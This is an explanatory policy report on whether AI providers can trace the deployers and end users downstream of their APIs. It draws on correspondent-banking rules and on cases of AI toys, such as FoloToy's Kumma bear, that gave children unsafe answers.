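# Know-your-customer's-customer checks for AI models: tracing downstream deployers and developer liability

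## Who stands between an AI developer and the people who use its model?

In a know-your-customer's-customer (KYCC) check, a business looks into whom its direct customers serve. The idea comes from banking, where one bank often processes payments for another bank's customers. It has become relevant to artificial intelligence because developers of large models sell access to other businesses, which build products on the models or resell the access. The person who uses the model may have no dealings with its developer.

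In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a student uses a tutoring app made by a small company. The company buys access to several models from a gateway, an openly run service that routes many customers' requests to several developers' models. The gateway gets Anthropic's Claude models from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS sells Claude to its enterprise customers through a platform named Bedrock (Fortune, 2026). When the student asks about photosynthesis, the question passes through all of these companies' systems, and the answer comes back the same way.

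| Party | Has a contract with | Sees the question? | Knows the student's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | The student and the gateway | Yes | Usually, if the app requires an account |
| Gateway | The app maker and AWS | Its servers handle it; its own terms settle whether it keeps a copy | Not unless the app maker passes it on |
| AWS | The gateway and Anthropic | Its servers handle it; storage depends on the model and the account's settings | No |
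| Anthropic | AWS | For some models only | No |

According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts to earlier Claude models on Amazon Bedrock stayed inside AWS. Anyone who wants to use Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, must accept a setting that sends prompts and answers to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days and may have people review them. Anthropic applies a retention period of at least 30 days to its Fable and Mythos models on every platform that carries them, including Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores traffic only when an automated classifier flags it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

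AWS lets the account holder choose the retention setting, and blocks requests to a model that requires storage if the account forbids it. In the tutoring example, the gateway holds the account, so neither the student nor the app maker makes that choice. Even if a developer can read every prompt, the prompts arrive from a cloud account whose details don't show whether each one came from a student or a law firm.

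### The terms

All the traffic in the example runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send requests to another's. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) describes the sequence for AI services: the customer's software sends a request, the company running the model checks the account's credentials, and the customer's software receives the model's output.

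A provider is a company that develops a model and sells access to it, usually called the developer in writing on legal liability. A deployer is a company or person that puts a provider's model into a product or service that others use (the EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly). A direct customer holds the account or contract with the provider, and its own customers, whether businesses or individuals, are second-tier customers. An intermediary is a direct customer that passes model access on to others. In the example, AWS is both Anthropic's direct customer and an intermediary, the gateway is a second-tier customer, and the app maker and the student are further down the chain.

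These labels describe positions, which a company can change without changing its product. If the app maker had opened an account with Anthropic, it would have been a direct customer and the student a second-tier one. The tutoring app would have carried the same risks, but the provider would have known far more about it.

Under know your customer (KYC) rules, a company identifies its direct customers, verifies their identities and establishes what they will do. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, lists steps an AI company could borrow from banks: asking for identity documents, asking about intended use, drawing up a risk profile for each customer, and monitoring inputs and outputs for suspicious patterns. Know your customer's customer (KYCC) extends some or all of these steps to the customers of those direct customers.

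### How many customers, and how many layers

The number of API accounts at the largest providers is not public, but other figures give a sense of scale. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that 2 million businesses use its models, a total not limited to the API (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*, 2026). At its developer conference in October 2025, it said that 4 million developers had built with its technology, a cumulative count that includes people who tried it once (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's IPO filing counts only customers above $100,000, of which it has 11,900 (Rijo, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 2026).

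If one employee spent an hour checking each customer, Anthropic's 11,900 large accounts would take between six and seven working years, which a small team could manage. OpenAI's 2 million businesses would take more than a thousand working years. None of these customer totals includes the second tier.

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Drawing on a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained, 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, noted that Amazon and Google collect payment even from some customers who have signed a contract with Anthropic itself. In those sales, the cloud company acts more as a payment processor than a reseller. The 48% figure therefore overstates how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers it cannot identify.

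Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort the members of the whole network into six roles: infrastructure suppliers, data suppliers, model suppliers, intermediaries, user-facing companies and users. Intermediaries in their scheme typically never interact with the end user. They also found that these networks often grow with little documentation of who depends on whom, and that the parties are often anonymous to one another.

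*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest map so far, covering about 9,700 organisations. Software collected more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs, and a language model identified which organisations in each document had dealings with each other. Counting only supply relationships, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 are within two steps downstream of Anthropic. OpenAI has direct supply ties, in either direction, with 311 organisations, so at least 541 of the 852 are connected to it only through another organisation. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

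These counts err in both directions. The second step can involve goods unrelated to the first, so a firm that rents only computing power from Microsoft may appear downstream of OpenAI. The counts also miss firms, because private deals leave no public documents and a five-person app company rarely makes the news. OpenAI claims more than two thousand business users for every organisation that Cen and colleagues could place within two steps of it. Their map is good evidence that chains of two or more links are common, but it cannot show how many exist.

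Some deployers also alter the model before offering it to the public. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models (train them further) on their own legal data. The provider supplies the base model and computing power, the downstream firm supplies the data and expertise, and the end user gets a specialised version that the provider does not market.

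Occasionally, a provider has an account for the end user. The Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026) reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* that OpenAI introduced a "Sign in with ChatGPT" feature in September 2026, which lets people use their own ChatGPT subscription allowance inside the products of 16 partner companies. An end user who signs in this way is OpenAI's customer as well as the partner's. Sixteen partners is a small exception among 2 million businesses, but the feature shows that a provider can design a product to give it a direct account relationship with end users.

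### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far assumes that someone in the chain has an account with the provider, but no one needs an account if a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) contrasts this with keeping the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can require a login, monitor use, block people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that releases the weights can do none of this afterwards. Recipients can copy the file, pass it on and retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

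When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies may still have accounts for the people who use it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates a model's creators from its hosts, who run it and may offer it to others through an API. A company that hosts downloaded weights has its own customers and could question them, but the creator has no customer to ask about. A company that runs the weights on its own machines is on nobody's customer list. KYCC checks can therefore cover only models that people use through someone else's servers, and the developer can start those checks only if it has kept the weights.

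### Who they are, what they build, who uses it

Proposals for customer checks often treat three questions as one: who the party is, what it is building and who uses the result. A single form might answer all three for a person who signs up and uses a model alone, but in a chain of deployers, different parties have the answers.

BlueDot gives an example that shows why a customer's identity matters. A genuine cybersecurity firm might reasonably use AI to search a bank's systems for weaknesses so that the bank can repair them, but an AI company should refuse the same help to an unknown entity in North Korea. Javadi and colleagues describe a case where identity is little help. One customer uses an object-recognition service to run a warehouse and another uses it for video surveillance, and both may be properly registered companies with valid credit cards. To tell them apart, the provider has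 to learn about each customer's product. Knowing the product is not enough either, since people can use a tool that finds weaknesses in software to fix them or to break in.

The answers also go out of date at different rates. A company's legal identity seldom changes, and a provider can check it against public registers. Its product may change with every release, so a description given at sign-up soon becomes inaccurate. Its users change hourly, and usually only the deployer has a record of them. A check at account opening is therefore best at establishing the company's identity and worst at establishing who its users are, even though the users are what the provider is least able to see for itself in a long chain.

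### Three ways that harm happens downstream

Shevlane distinguishes people who misuse AI systems out of malice from those who merely disregard the risks. In a supply chain, the deployer and the end user are different people, and either may be at fault. A provider would therefore want to detect three situations, and information that helps detect one can be useless for the others.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines, tests it poorly, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The company is careless but honest. It gives its real name, describes its product accurately and passes any identity check. What the provider would need to know is that the product gives medical advice, whether patients or doctors read it, what instructions the company has given the model and what testing it did. The patients' names would add nothing. (Whether the provider shares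 the legal responsibility is a matter for product liability law.)

A deployer that sets out to do harm calls for nearly the opposite approach. For example, a company whose actual business is generating fraudulent investment pitches will lie about its product, so asking about the product is pointless on its own. It is more useful for the provider to know who really owns the company, whether it has already banned the same people under another name, and whether the traffic matches the declared purpose. A supposed recipe app should not be producing thousands of letters about guaranteed returns. If this deployer buys through a gateway, the provider may spot the letters and still not know whose they are. It then needs the gateway to name the customer, or at least to cut that customer off. This is harder with relays, which are unauthorised resellers that forward other people's requests through accounts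 they control, because hiding the customer may be part of what they sell.

An honest deployer can have a harmful user. For example, one of a coding assistant's 10,000 subscribers might be using it to write malicious software. Checking the deployer's identity and inspecting its product would reveal nothing wrong. The records that Javadi and colleagues list as available to the provider running the model, such as account credentials and the internet address a request came from, will often identify the deployer's server rather than the subscriber. The provider has to separate one subscriber's requests from everyone else's and connect them over time, because a harmful project may consist of many requests that look innocent individually. It could do this with an unchanging code for each user instead of a name, which the deployer could keep in case the police ask for it. Without such a code, the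 provider can either block the requests it happens to recognise or close the deployer's account, which would also cut off the other 9,999 subscribers.

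## What do banks have to know about their customers' customers?

Banks that move money for other banks have much the same problem as the provider of the coding assistant. One of the thousands of people behind an account may be a criminal, and another company holds the records. The international rules require less of these banks than the phrase "know your customer's customer" suggests. A bank must know the other bank well and understand in general terms whom that bank serves. It has to ask about individual customers only when a payment looks odd, except where those customers can operate the account themselves.

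### One payment, from Fiji to Ohio

Suppose a bakery in Fiji buys an oven for $8,000 from a manufacturer in Ohio. The bakery's bank has no American branch, so it keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York. A bank that provides banking services to another bank, as the New York bank does here, is called a correspondent. The Fijian bank is the respondent, and its customers' payments pass through the correspondent.

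The bakery gives the order to its bank, which checked the bakery's identity when it opened the account. The Fijian bank takes the money from the bakery's account and sends the New York bank a message naming the payer and the recipient over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions. Software at the New York bank compares the names with sanctions lists and looks for suspicious patterns. If it finds nothing, the New York bank deducts $8,000 from the Fijian bank's dollar account and pays the manufacturer's bank, which credits the manufacturer. Smets (2025) points out in *Cross-border payments* that every bank along the chain runs its own compliance checks, which duplicates work and causes delay. If neither bank has an account with the other, the payment may have to pass through several correspondents, each sending its own message.

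The New York bank has moved the bakery's money without dealing with the bakery. It has a name and an amount, but probably little idea of what the money was for. Sometimes a correspondent cannot even pick out the individual payments, because banks often combine many small remittances into a single transfer, according to the World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015).

### What the correspondent must do first

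The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, which countries then write into their own laws. Its Recommendation 13 covers cross-border correspondent banking. A bank must first carry out normal customer due diligence on the respondent, which amounts to a KYC check that also covers its owners. The text of the Recommendation published by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, then adds five duties:

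1. Gather enough information to understand the respondent's business fully, and judge from public sources its reputation and the quality of its supervision, including whether the authorities have investigated it or taken action against it over money laundering or terrorist financing.
2. Assess the respondent's controls against money laundering and terrorist financing.
3. Get senior management's approval before starting the relationship.
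4. Understand clearly which bank is responsible for what.
5. If the respondent's customers can use the account directly, make sure that the respondent has carried out due diligence on them and can supply the results on request.

The Recommendation also bans dealings with shell banks, which have no real presence in the country that licensed them and belong to no supervised financial group. The correspondent must satisfy itself that its respondents don't let shell banks use their accounts.

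Only the fifth duty concerns individual customers of the respondent. Even so, some banks worried that regulators expected them to check everyone whose money they moved. FATF tried to settle the matter in its *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (October 2016). In paragraph 3, FATF acknowledged that the term KYCC had caused a lot of confusion and wrote that there was "no expectation, intention or requirement" for correspondents to conduct due diligence on their respondents' customers. The guidance is not binding, and national regulators can ask for more.

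The position has not changed in the latest text from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together national bank supervisors. *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing*, published in January 2026, still cites FATF's paragraph 3 as the authority on this point. The committee adds that a correspondent need not duplicate customer data that its respondent already holds.

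Paragraphs 18 to 22 of FATF's guidance set out what the correspondent should know instead. It should find out what types of customer the respondent means to serve through the account, how it will serve them, how many payments to expect and of what value, and which activities the respondent considers high-risk. It should also understand the respondent's products, its target markets and the countries where it operates. In the example, the New York bank would learn that the Fijian bank serves small importers, hotels and families who receive money from abroad. It would learn nothing about the bakery, but it could compare actual payments with the forecast and notice a sudden tenfold rise.

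Since the correspondent leaves the individual checks to the respondent, it has to examine how well the respondent does them. FATF expects it to review the respondent's systems and confirm that an internal or external auditor independently tests them. For a riskier respondent, the correspondent may also read the audit, interview compliance staff or visit. FATF also suggests a written agreement, which can specify who else may use the account, limit the type or volume of payments, and set terms for requesting information.

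### When the customer is another bank

The Fijian bank may have other banks as customers. A savings bank on a neighbouring island, too small for a New York bank to want its business, could hold a dollar account with the Fijian bank and send its own customers' payments through it. This is called a nested relationship, because other institutions reach the correspondent through its respondent. There are then two banks between the New York bank and the person paying.

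The Basel Committee considers nesting a generally legitimate part of correspondent banking because it gives small local banks access to international payments, but it warns that nesting can obscure who is using the account. FATF therefore wants the correspondent to know that nested relationships exist, where the nested banks do business and what transactions their customers make. The correspondent should also understand how the respondent controls these relationships, including whether it has the staff and systems to review the transactions. The respondent should include every party in its payment instructions.

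FATF also expects the correspondent to have a way to detect nested relationships that the respondent has not disclosed, and to follow up when it finds one. FATF does not prescribe a method. The New York bank might notice an unfamiliar bank's name in the payment messages, or far more traffic than the Fijian bank had forecast.

The Basel Committee wants respondents to state whether they have nested relationships, both when the account opens and at later reviews, but says in a footnote that they need not list them. To judge the risk, the correspondent may consider how many institutions the respondent serves, of what type, and whether they are in the respondent's own country, which the respondent presumably knows best. The New York bank could therefore approve an account knowing that four Pacific savings banks will use it, without asking for their names.

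Three of the 20 large international banks in the World Bank's survey classed nested banks as high-risk customers. These three accepted that they had no duty to check their respondents' customers, but they were restricting nested payments anyway because they could not verify how carefully the nested banks had checked their own customers.

### Asking about one payment

After the account opens, the correspondent monitors the payments through it. Suppose the bakery, which normally sends a few thousand dollars at a time, sends $400,000 to a machinery dealer in a third country, and the New York bank's software flags the payment. Under paragraph 32 of FATF's guidance, the bank's staff can then send the Fijian bank a targeted request for information about that transaction.

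FATF gives examples of what the correspondent might ask:

- how long the respondent has had the customer, and whether it rates the customer as high-risk
- who owns the business and where its money comes from
- why the customer made the payment and how it is connected to the recipient
- what goods or services changed hands, if the payment message does not explain it
- whether the payment fits the customer's history

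The correspondent need not ask all of these questions, and whether it asks about the customer at all depends on how risky the payment looks. FATF maintains that such a request doesn't amount to due diligence on the respondent's customer. It differs mainly in that the correspondent investigates one customer, after a particular payment prompts it to, and uses records the respondent already has. The correspondent usually asks after the payment has gone through, so the request can explain a suspicious payment or lead to a report to the authorities, but it will seldom stop the payment. FATF mentions real-time monitoring as an option for higher-risk relationships.

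If the respondent answers late or vaguely, the correspondent may conclude that it cannot manage its own risks. The correspondent may then report the transaction as suspicious and reassess the whole relationship. FATF also tells correspondents to consider past failures to answer when deciding how closely to monitor a respondent.

Sanctions law gives a cautious bank reason to check more than FATF asks. A bank can use its judgement about whether a payment looks like money laundering, but it has no discretion when a payment benefits someone under sanctions. Large banks told the World Bank that they checked a respondent's customer when their software raised a sanctions or money-laundering concern, although most countries' laws did not explicitly require it. They doubted that relying on the respondent's checks would be an adequate defence if those checks missed a sanctioned person. FATF later clarified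 what due diligence it expects, but following its guidance does not guarantee that a bank will avoid a sanctions penalty.

### The exception for customers who use the account directly

In ordinary correspondent banking, the bakery has to go through its own bank whenever it wants to pay someone in dollars. Some respondents instead let customers use the correspondent account directly. The bakery could then write cheques on the account in New York or pay money into it, much as if it were the New York bank's own customer. Bankers call this kind of account a payable-through account.

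The rules come closest to true KYCC here. FATF's guidance says the correspondent should have procedures that enable it to identify the ultimate user of the account, and should monitor the account more closely, in proportion to the risk. It should also satisfy itself that the respondent has carried out sufficient due diligence on each customer with direct access, can identify and monitor what those customers do, and can supply information about any of them on request.

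Even so, the correspondent does not have to repeat the checks. The respondent still examines the bakery's documents and keeps the file, but the New York bank must be able to find out who the bakery is and obtain that file. Recommendation 13 covers only the respondent's due diligence and its ability to hand over the results. The 2016 guidance adds the expectation that the correspondent can identify the ultimate user.

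The extra duty makes sense because the respondent no longer passes on each instruction and so has less chance to stop a bad one. FATF's rule depends on how much direct control a customer has over the account, not on how many companies stand between the customer and the correspondent. It requires the New York correspondent to be able to identify the bakery, which has a chequebook for the account, but not a person paying through a nested bank, who is further removed.

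### The retreat from correspondent banking

FATF wrote the 2016 guidance partly because correspondent banks were closing accounts. It uses the term "de-risking" for cutting off whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it.

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, tracked the decline through SWIFT messages. For each country, it counted the foreign banks that exchange payment messages with that country's banks (CPMI 2023). A bank that deals with several countries is counted several times, so the figures measure lost connections, not closed banks.

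| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–2022 |
|---|---|
| Northern America | −19% |
| Asia | −30% |
| Africa | −34% |
| Oceania | −38% |
| Americas outside Northern America | −47% |
| Caribbean | −52% |
| Melanesia, which includes Fiji | −63% |

Smets notes that payment volumes rose over the period, so demand for payments did not fall along with the number of correspondents. Small economies lost the largest share of their correspondents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, surveyed banks about the years from 2011 to mid-2016. Its *Correspondent Banking Data Report* (2017) shows that the number of surveyed correspondents serving the 15 largest economies fell by 3% on average. For the 55 economies with an annual output below $10 billion, it fell by 29%, to an average of about four.

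In a 2016 report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the CPMI, banks named uncertainty about KYCC and rising costs among their main reasons for cutting back on correspondent banking. In the World Bank's survey, 65% of the 20 large international banks listed the cost or impossibility of checking respondent banks' customers as a cause. Only 36% of banking authorities and 15% of local banks did, though correspondents do not always tell local banks why they are leaving.

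The FSB's figures suggest a much smaller role. The World Bank had asked banks to list the main causes of their terminations as a whole, whereas the FSB asked them in how many terminations each cause had played a significant role. In answers from 43 correspondent banks, the cost or impossibility of due diligence played a part in 0.8% of terminations. In another 6.9%, the respondent brought in too little business to justify the due diligence it required. Business strategy, which includes closing dormant accounts, played a part in 40.7%, and lack of profit in 21.5%. (Banks could give several reasons for one termination.)

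Neither survey measures uncertainty about KYCC separately. The FSB's categories cover due diligence in general, and its breakdown of causes leaves out American and Swiss banks. Some banks worried about KYCC may also have chosen "overall risk appetite", which was a factor in 19.5% of terminations. One respondent told the World Bank that "what we have is a fear based approach" instead of a risk-based one.

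The number of active correspondents fell faster in 2017 than in 2016 in six of the CPMI's seven main regions, all but Africa, even though FATF had issued its clarification on KYCC in October 2016. If confusion about KYCC had been a major cause of the decline, the clarification should have slowed it. Other pressures may have hidden some benefit, and banks may have been slow to trust the guidance. Still, together with the FSB's figures, this suggests that confusion about KYCC was a real but minor cause, and that many relationships earned too little to be worth keeping.

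The cost of ordinary checks helps explain why small respondents suffered most. The FSB cites a British study that put the cost of taking on a respondent at £2,300 to £3,300, plus £1,400 to £2,000 a year to maintain the relationship. A large bank sending thousands of payments a day easily covers that cost, but a small island bank may not, even if its customers are honest.

The losses also reach respondents' customers. FATF warns that respondents may drop the riskiest ones to stay on good terms with a correspondent. One bank in a small offshore centre told the World Bank that it had closed the accounts of all its money transfer companies to avoid losing access to dollars. A quarter of the banks in the FSB's survey had rerouted payments through different countries since 2011, which probably means more intermediaries per payment. A correspondent that closes an account to escape an opaque relationship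 can therefore still handle the same customers' payments, but through an additional bank.

FATF asks correspondents to try other measures first, such as refusing a particular transaction or restricting certain services while the respondent fixes the problem. If they decide to end the relationship, they should consider giving notice so that the respondent can find another bank.

### What the banking model depends on

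A correspondent can leave checking the bakery to the Fijian bank because the law already requires that bank to do it. The Fijian bank needs a licence, and a supervisor can inspect its files and punish it for failures. The ban on shell banks keeps out respondents that no one effectively supervises. In the United States and the European Union, by contrast, a company can resell access to an AI model without a bank-style licence, and no supervisor routinely inspects how it vets its customers. A provider that relies on a gateway's checks is therefore relying mostly on its contract with the gateway.

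Auditors examine banks' controls against money laundering, including how banks identify customers. Large cloud companies also hire outside auditors, mainly to test security and data handling. A provider could ask an intermediary to have its customer checks audited too, but the auditor would have no common standard comparable to FATF's to judge them by.

Payment messages are the hardest part of the banking rules for AI providers to match. Under FATF's rules, a cross-border payment must carry information about both the payer and the recipient, and the respondent must verify the payer's details. The Basel Committee tells correspondents to watch for fields filled with meaningless text, such as "one of my customers". It also encourages use of the Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies. An AI request shows which account sent it. Some providers let an intermediary add a code for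 the end user, but no industry-wide rule requires every intermediary to add one and pass it along the chain.

AI providers have one advantage over banks. A correspondent bank sees names and amounts but often has to ask what a payment was for. An AI provider that can read the prompts may already have a good idea of what the user is trying to do, and would need the intermediary mainly to identify the user.

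## What do AI providers ask before someone builds on their models?

In early 2026, anyone with an email address and a credit card could open a developer account at four of the five AI companies tested by the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. PIRG went through the sign-up process at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic to learn how chatbots meant for adults were ending up inside children's toys, and published the results in March 2026 as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the first four asked "no substantive vetting questions". Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

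The testers then used their accounts to build a chatbot that behaved like an AI teddy bear. They succeeded on three of the platforms (Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's) in less than 15 minutes each time, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News story.

| Provider | Asked whether the product was for minors? | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Did PIRG build the bear there? |
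|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 18 | Yes |
| Google | No | 13 | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | 13 | Yes |
| Meta | No | 13 | No |
| xAI | No | 13 | No |

### Asking a question and acting on the answer

Anthropic asked about minors, and the testers still built the bear on its platform. An honest "yes" would not have been grounds for refusal, because Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds safeguards suited to their age and tells users that the product runs on AI. But that answer could have led Anthropic to ask about the safeguards, or to make the developer wait while someone looked at the design. The bear took less than 15 minutes to build, which left little time for either. A correspondent bank, by contrast, needs senior management's approval before it takes on a respondent.

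Anthropic required organisations to accept extra guidelines on products for under-18s, but NBC News found that these guidelines did not appear when a developer signed up as an individual. Someone running a one-person toy business could therefore truthfully choose "individual" and never see guidelines that were meant for them.

Developers may also lie. In November 2026, a coalition of child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted the toy for children as young as 3 while showing an age setting of 16 to 18, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A seller who lists conflicting ages would presumably give an AI provider whichever one caused less trouble.

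Asking developers whether their products are for children is still worthwhile. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children. The provider could then buy and test the toys, as PIRG does, or apply stricter filters to those accounts. If a developer had lied, the provider would have a simple reason to close the account.

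Google had the strictest written rule of the five providers but asked developers nothing that would help enforce it. Its terms bar developers from using its models in any service directed at under-18s or likely to reach them. PIRG found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models, and more than 20 whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's. Some of these claims may be false, since a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems.

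In some cases, a provider may already know what a customer is building. Google has published a case study about Miko, whose Miko 3 robot is for children aged 5 to 10. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) took the case study to imply that Google's Gemini model helps keep Miko's products child-friendly. Google may have agreed separate terms with Miko. If it did not, a sign-up question would have told Google nothing new, because it already knew who the customer was and what it made.

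PIRG's sign-up test cannot show whether a provider would have noticed a finished toy from its traffic, because the bears were prototypes that no child used. A bear that went on sale gives better evidence about that.

### The Kumma bear

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma for $99. A child held down a button in the bear's paw and spoke, and the bear gave a reply generated by a language model over the internet. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but the owner could choose another model on a website.

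Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys, including Kumma, a bear running on GPT-4o. One toy could not stay connected to the internet, and Kumma had the weakest safeguards of the other three. It said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while recommending that the child ask an adult. In short conversations about mature topics, it tended to offer a little information and then change the subject. In conversations of up to an hour, the researchers brought up sexual topics, and Kumma discussed them in explicit detail and introduced new ones. The researchers accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions.

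OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so FoloToy's own precautions were important. OpenAI offers its customers tools for detecting harmful content, but FoloToy told PIRG that it had developed its own moderation system instead, according to the technology news site Futurism.

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) mentions the widely reported advice on lighting matches in its account of why OpenAI acted against FoloToy. But in PIRG's tests, the bear gave the step-by-step instructions after the researchers had switched it to a model from Mistral, a French company. A single product can use several providers' models, and each provider receives only the conversations that go to its own models. OpenAI could not have found that exchange in its records, and cutting off FoloToy's access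 to GPT-4o would not have prevented it.

The consumer group PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling all its toys during a safety audit. OpenAI says it runs automated classifiers on API traffic to help protect minors. The classifiers may have flagged some of the bear's conversations, but OpenAI announced no action until PIRG had bought the toy, talked to it and published the results.

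### Which model did the bear use afterwards?

FoloToy put Kumma back on sale before the end of November, after what it described as a full week of review. It has given several accounts of what the bear runs on. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the website where owners choose a model. FoloToy's main site named Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). In December, FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News that the company ran partly on GPT-5.

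Landymore took the GPT-5.1 options as a sign that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. OpenAI has since said twice that FoloToy was still banned. It told NBC News in December, in a statement that *AI toys for kids* (2025) reproduces, and it told PIRG for the March 2026 report, when FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1.

Both companies could be telling the truth. FoloToy might have opened a new account under another name, which would have been easy if sign-up worked as it did for PIRG's testers. It might also have reached OpenAI's models through an intermediary. ByteDance has had access to them through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a toy connected to a ByteDance platform could in principle use an OpenAI model without FoloToy holding an OpenAI account. This route is a guess, and FoloToy may have advertised a model it didn't have.

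In December 2025, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children about kinks or how to light matches (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). The bear also cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, when PIRG tested it for a November 2026 report. If FoloToy's account of its models is true, the bad publicity improved the bear more than the ban did.

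### A toymaker missing from the customer list

Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, makes a plastic rabbit for children as young as 3 and advertises it as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. PIRG found in December 2025 that the rabbit would discuss sexual topics. When Harding asked about it, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, and was investigating.

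Even if accurate, that reply doesn't settle whether the rabbit uses OpenAI's models. A search of the customer list finds a company only if it opened an account under its own name, and a search by domain finds it only if its own systems send the requests. If Alilo hired a software firm to run the chatbot, or bought access through a reseller, the account and the traffic would belong to someone else. The advertising claim could also be false.

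The privacy policy of Curio, another toymaker, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information, but OpenAI told NBC News that Curio was not a customer either.

OpenAI had an account to suspend in Kumma's case, but it had none in Alilo's name. Daily Voice reports that when PIRG tested Alilo's rabbit again in November 2026, it still gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to look for bleach and knives.

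### Checks on identity and purpose

A customer who loses an account can get another email address in minutes. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a stronger check for organisations that use its API. To use some of its more advanced models, an organisation had to submit a government-issued identity document belonging to one of its members, and the same document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new company name, but the developer could still use a colleague's passport, and OpenAI learns nothing about the product from the check.

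By late 2025, AWS also required a company using Anthropic's models on Bedrock for the first time to fill in a form giving its name, website, industry, intended users and planned use. In the tutoring example, the gateway would fill in the form and could truthfully say that it routes requests for other businesses. An app maker that joined the gateway a month later would not fill in a form for AWS.

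Age limits apply mainly to providers' own consumer products. A nine-year-old may not open a ChatGPT account, but OpenAI lets toymakers use its models in products for children that age. xAI excludes children under 13 in its consumer terms but not in its terms for business customers.

By December 2026, Amazon's online shop was vetting AI toys more closely than most of the providers had vetted PIRG's testers. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that brands now need Amazon's approval to sell such toys and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Amazon removed products from Miko, Curio and Alilo, among others. The advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the change but said that a few toys had slipped through and that it was unclear how the approval would work. A shop has an advantage over a provider because it can examine a finished toy, while a developer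 may have only a plan to show at sign-up.

New laws give providers another reason to ask what their customers make. California's four-year ban on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban covers toys intended for children 12 and under and takes effect on 22 February. Both bans apply to the companies that make and sell the toys, but a provider cannot tell which of its customers are affected if it has never asked which ones make toys.

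### What deployers agree to

Providers that check little at sign-up depend on what the customer promises in the contract. OpenAI's *Business terms* let a customer build the API into its own applications and offer those to end users, but not resell or lease access to its account. These terms clearly allow a tutoring app and forbid selling the account's login details. An app that passes every prompt to the model unchanged is harder to classify, because its users get much the same thing as they would from resold access. xAI similarly lets business customers combine its API with their own products and offer the result to end users, but generally bars them from transferring the access itself.

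The same OpenAI terms make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its application. Other clauses add to the burden:

- The customer alone must make sure that its use of the service complies with sanctions and export controls, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, which tracks changes to the contract.
- OpenAI promises to protect API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer can lose that protection because of what its end users knew or should have known.

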